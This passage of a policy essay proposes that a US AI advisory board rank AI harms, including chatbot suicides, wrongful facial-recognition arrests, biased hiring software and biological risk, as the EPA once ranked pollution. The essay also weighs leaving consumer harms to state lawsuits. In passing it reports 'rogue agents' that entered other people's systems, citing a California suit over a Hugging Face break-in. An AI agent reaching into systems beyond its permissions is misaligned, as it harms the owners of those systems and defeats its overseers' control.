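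The public may also have good reasons for disagreeing with experts. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1987 that people judge a risk partly by whether they chose it, whether they can control it and how much they dread it, while experts tend to count deaths. Someone who lives beside a leaking dump did not agree to the risk, so it is reasonable to consider it worse than an equal risk from skiing.

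Wrongful arrests based on facial recognition raise the same issue. The eight known cases, in a country of 340 million, would rank near the bottom of any list based on total harm, but much higher on one that considered who bears the harm or gave extra weight to harm the government inflicts on innocent people.

This is a strong objection to treating an expert ranking as final, but not to making one. An agency that never ranks its problems still has priorities, visible in its budget, and nobody has had to defend the value judgements behind them. The EPA's four separate lists at least let readers see where the experts had stopped measuring. A fifth list, showing which groups each problem affects most, would have addressed much of the criticism.

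### An AI version of the exercise

An AI board could copy the method without a new law. It could borrow perhaps 40 staff for a few months from CISA, the FTC, the FDA, CAISI, the intelligence agencies and the offices that enforce civil rights. The staff would agree on a list of about 20 problems, including those in this table, and rank them separately for death and injury, financial loss, loss of legal rights, and damage to national security. They would then compare the rankings with the money and staff time the government spends on each problem.

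| Problem | What the staff could use now | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and suicide | Court records and OpenAI's estimate of at-risk users | How many people the chatbot harmed or helped |
| Wrongful arrest | Documented cases and NIST's accuracy tests | The number of searches and resulting arrests |
| Biased hiring software | Complaints and lawsuits | Rejection rates by race, age and disability |
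| Agents entering other people's systems | Company disclosures and California's complaint | A full list of cases from every developer |
| Biological attack with AI's help | Laboratory trials and tests of models | How many people are trying, and how often they would succeed |

The exercise would be most likely to fail in the last column. The EPA's staff had to guess about many problems even with decades of toxicology and measurements of air and water, and AI staff would have to guess far more often. The 2024 sector assessments contained almost no estimates of likelihood, and experts' guesses for a biological attack could differ by a factor of 1,000.

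Even so, if the staff gave ranges and a problem ranked high even on its lowest estimate, the board could act on it. If the problem's rank depended entirely on which expert the board believed, the most useful next step would be to collect better data on it. The EPA's exercise also identified such gaps, and for AI a list of the missing data might be more valuable than the ranking.

AI also changes much faster than pollution. Radon was as dangerous in 1990 as in 1987, but a 2023 ranking of AI risks would have left out almost everything that agents did in 2026. The board would have to repeat the exercise every year, and a shorter, rougher version would be better than a thorough one published too late. The part about government spending would be easiest to update because it needs no forecasts about AI.

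It isn't obvious what the comparison would show. The EPA followed public worry too closely, but federal AI policy may not follow it closely enough, since lawsuits over chatbots and children have attracted wide attention and hardly appear on the task force's agenda. Or the staff might conclude that an even larger share of the money should go to cyberattacks.

### The case for leaving consumer harms to others

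Defenders of a narrow agenda usually argue that regulators and courts already deal with consumer harms, and there is a lot of truth in this. Kentucky's 2026 case against Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida and the eight states that filed in October have since sued OpenAI. Texas has also sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. In *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) interpreted the October suits as a sign that attorneys general are newly willing to act quickly against AI developers.

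Attorneys general can demand documents, and courts can order a company to pay or change its product, but an advisory board can do none of this. A small board that spent its first year on chatbots might add little to their work. Working on civil rights would also expose the board to political attack. Trump's AI Action Plan recommended deleting references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's risk framework, so his appointees might close a board that put biased software near the top of its list.

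However, if a pending case were reason enough for a board to ignore chatbots and suicide, it would also be a reason to ignore much of what a security-minded board wants to examine, including rogue agents. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the FTC's demands cover security incidents.

The authorities also don't cover every consumer harm equally well. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law, which covers practices that hurt one group more than another even if nobody intended it. Biased software often discriminates this way. People like Mobley can still sue, but first they have to suspect that a program rejected them.

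Lawsuits also tend to change one company's practices at a time. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on its social media platforms, Fortune reported. Meta promised stronger safety measures, but these did not bind its competitors. The settlement also ended a trial before there could be a verdict on the evidence.

The best argument against the narrow agenda is that none of these authorities is responsible for comparing harms. The judge in Iowa will not consider whether wrongful arrests deserve more attention than bad medical advice, and the FDA has no reason to weigh either against a cyberattack on a power company. The FTC probably comes closest, because it can order companies to provide information for a general study without accusing them of anything. In September 2025, it sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots act as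 companions. But that study compares companies that may cause similar harm, so it can't show whether companion chatbots are a larger problem than hiring software.

This reply justifies including consumer and civil rights harms in the comparison, though the board wouldn't have to investigate them all. The board could leave the suits against OpenAI to the states and use whatever evidence the suits make public. In the meantime, it should not expect too much from the companies. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and a board without subpoena power would have even less leverage.
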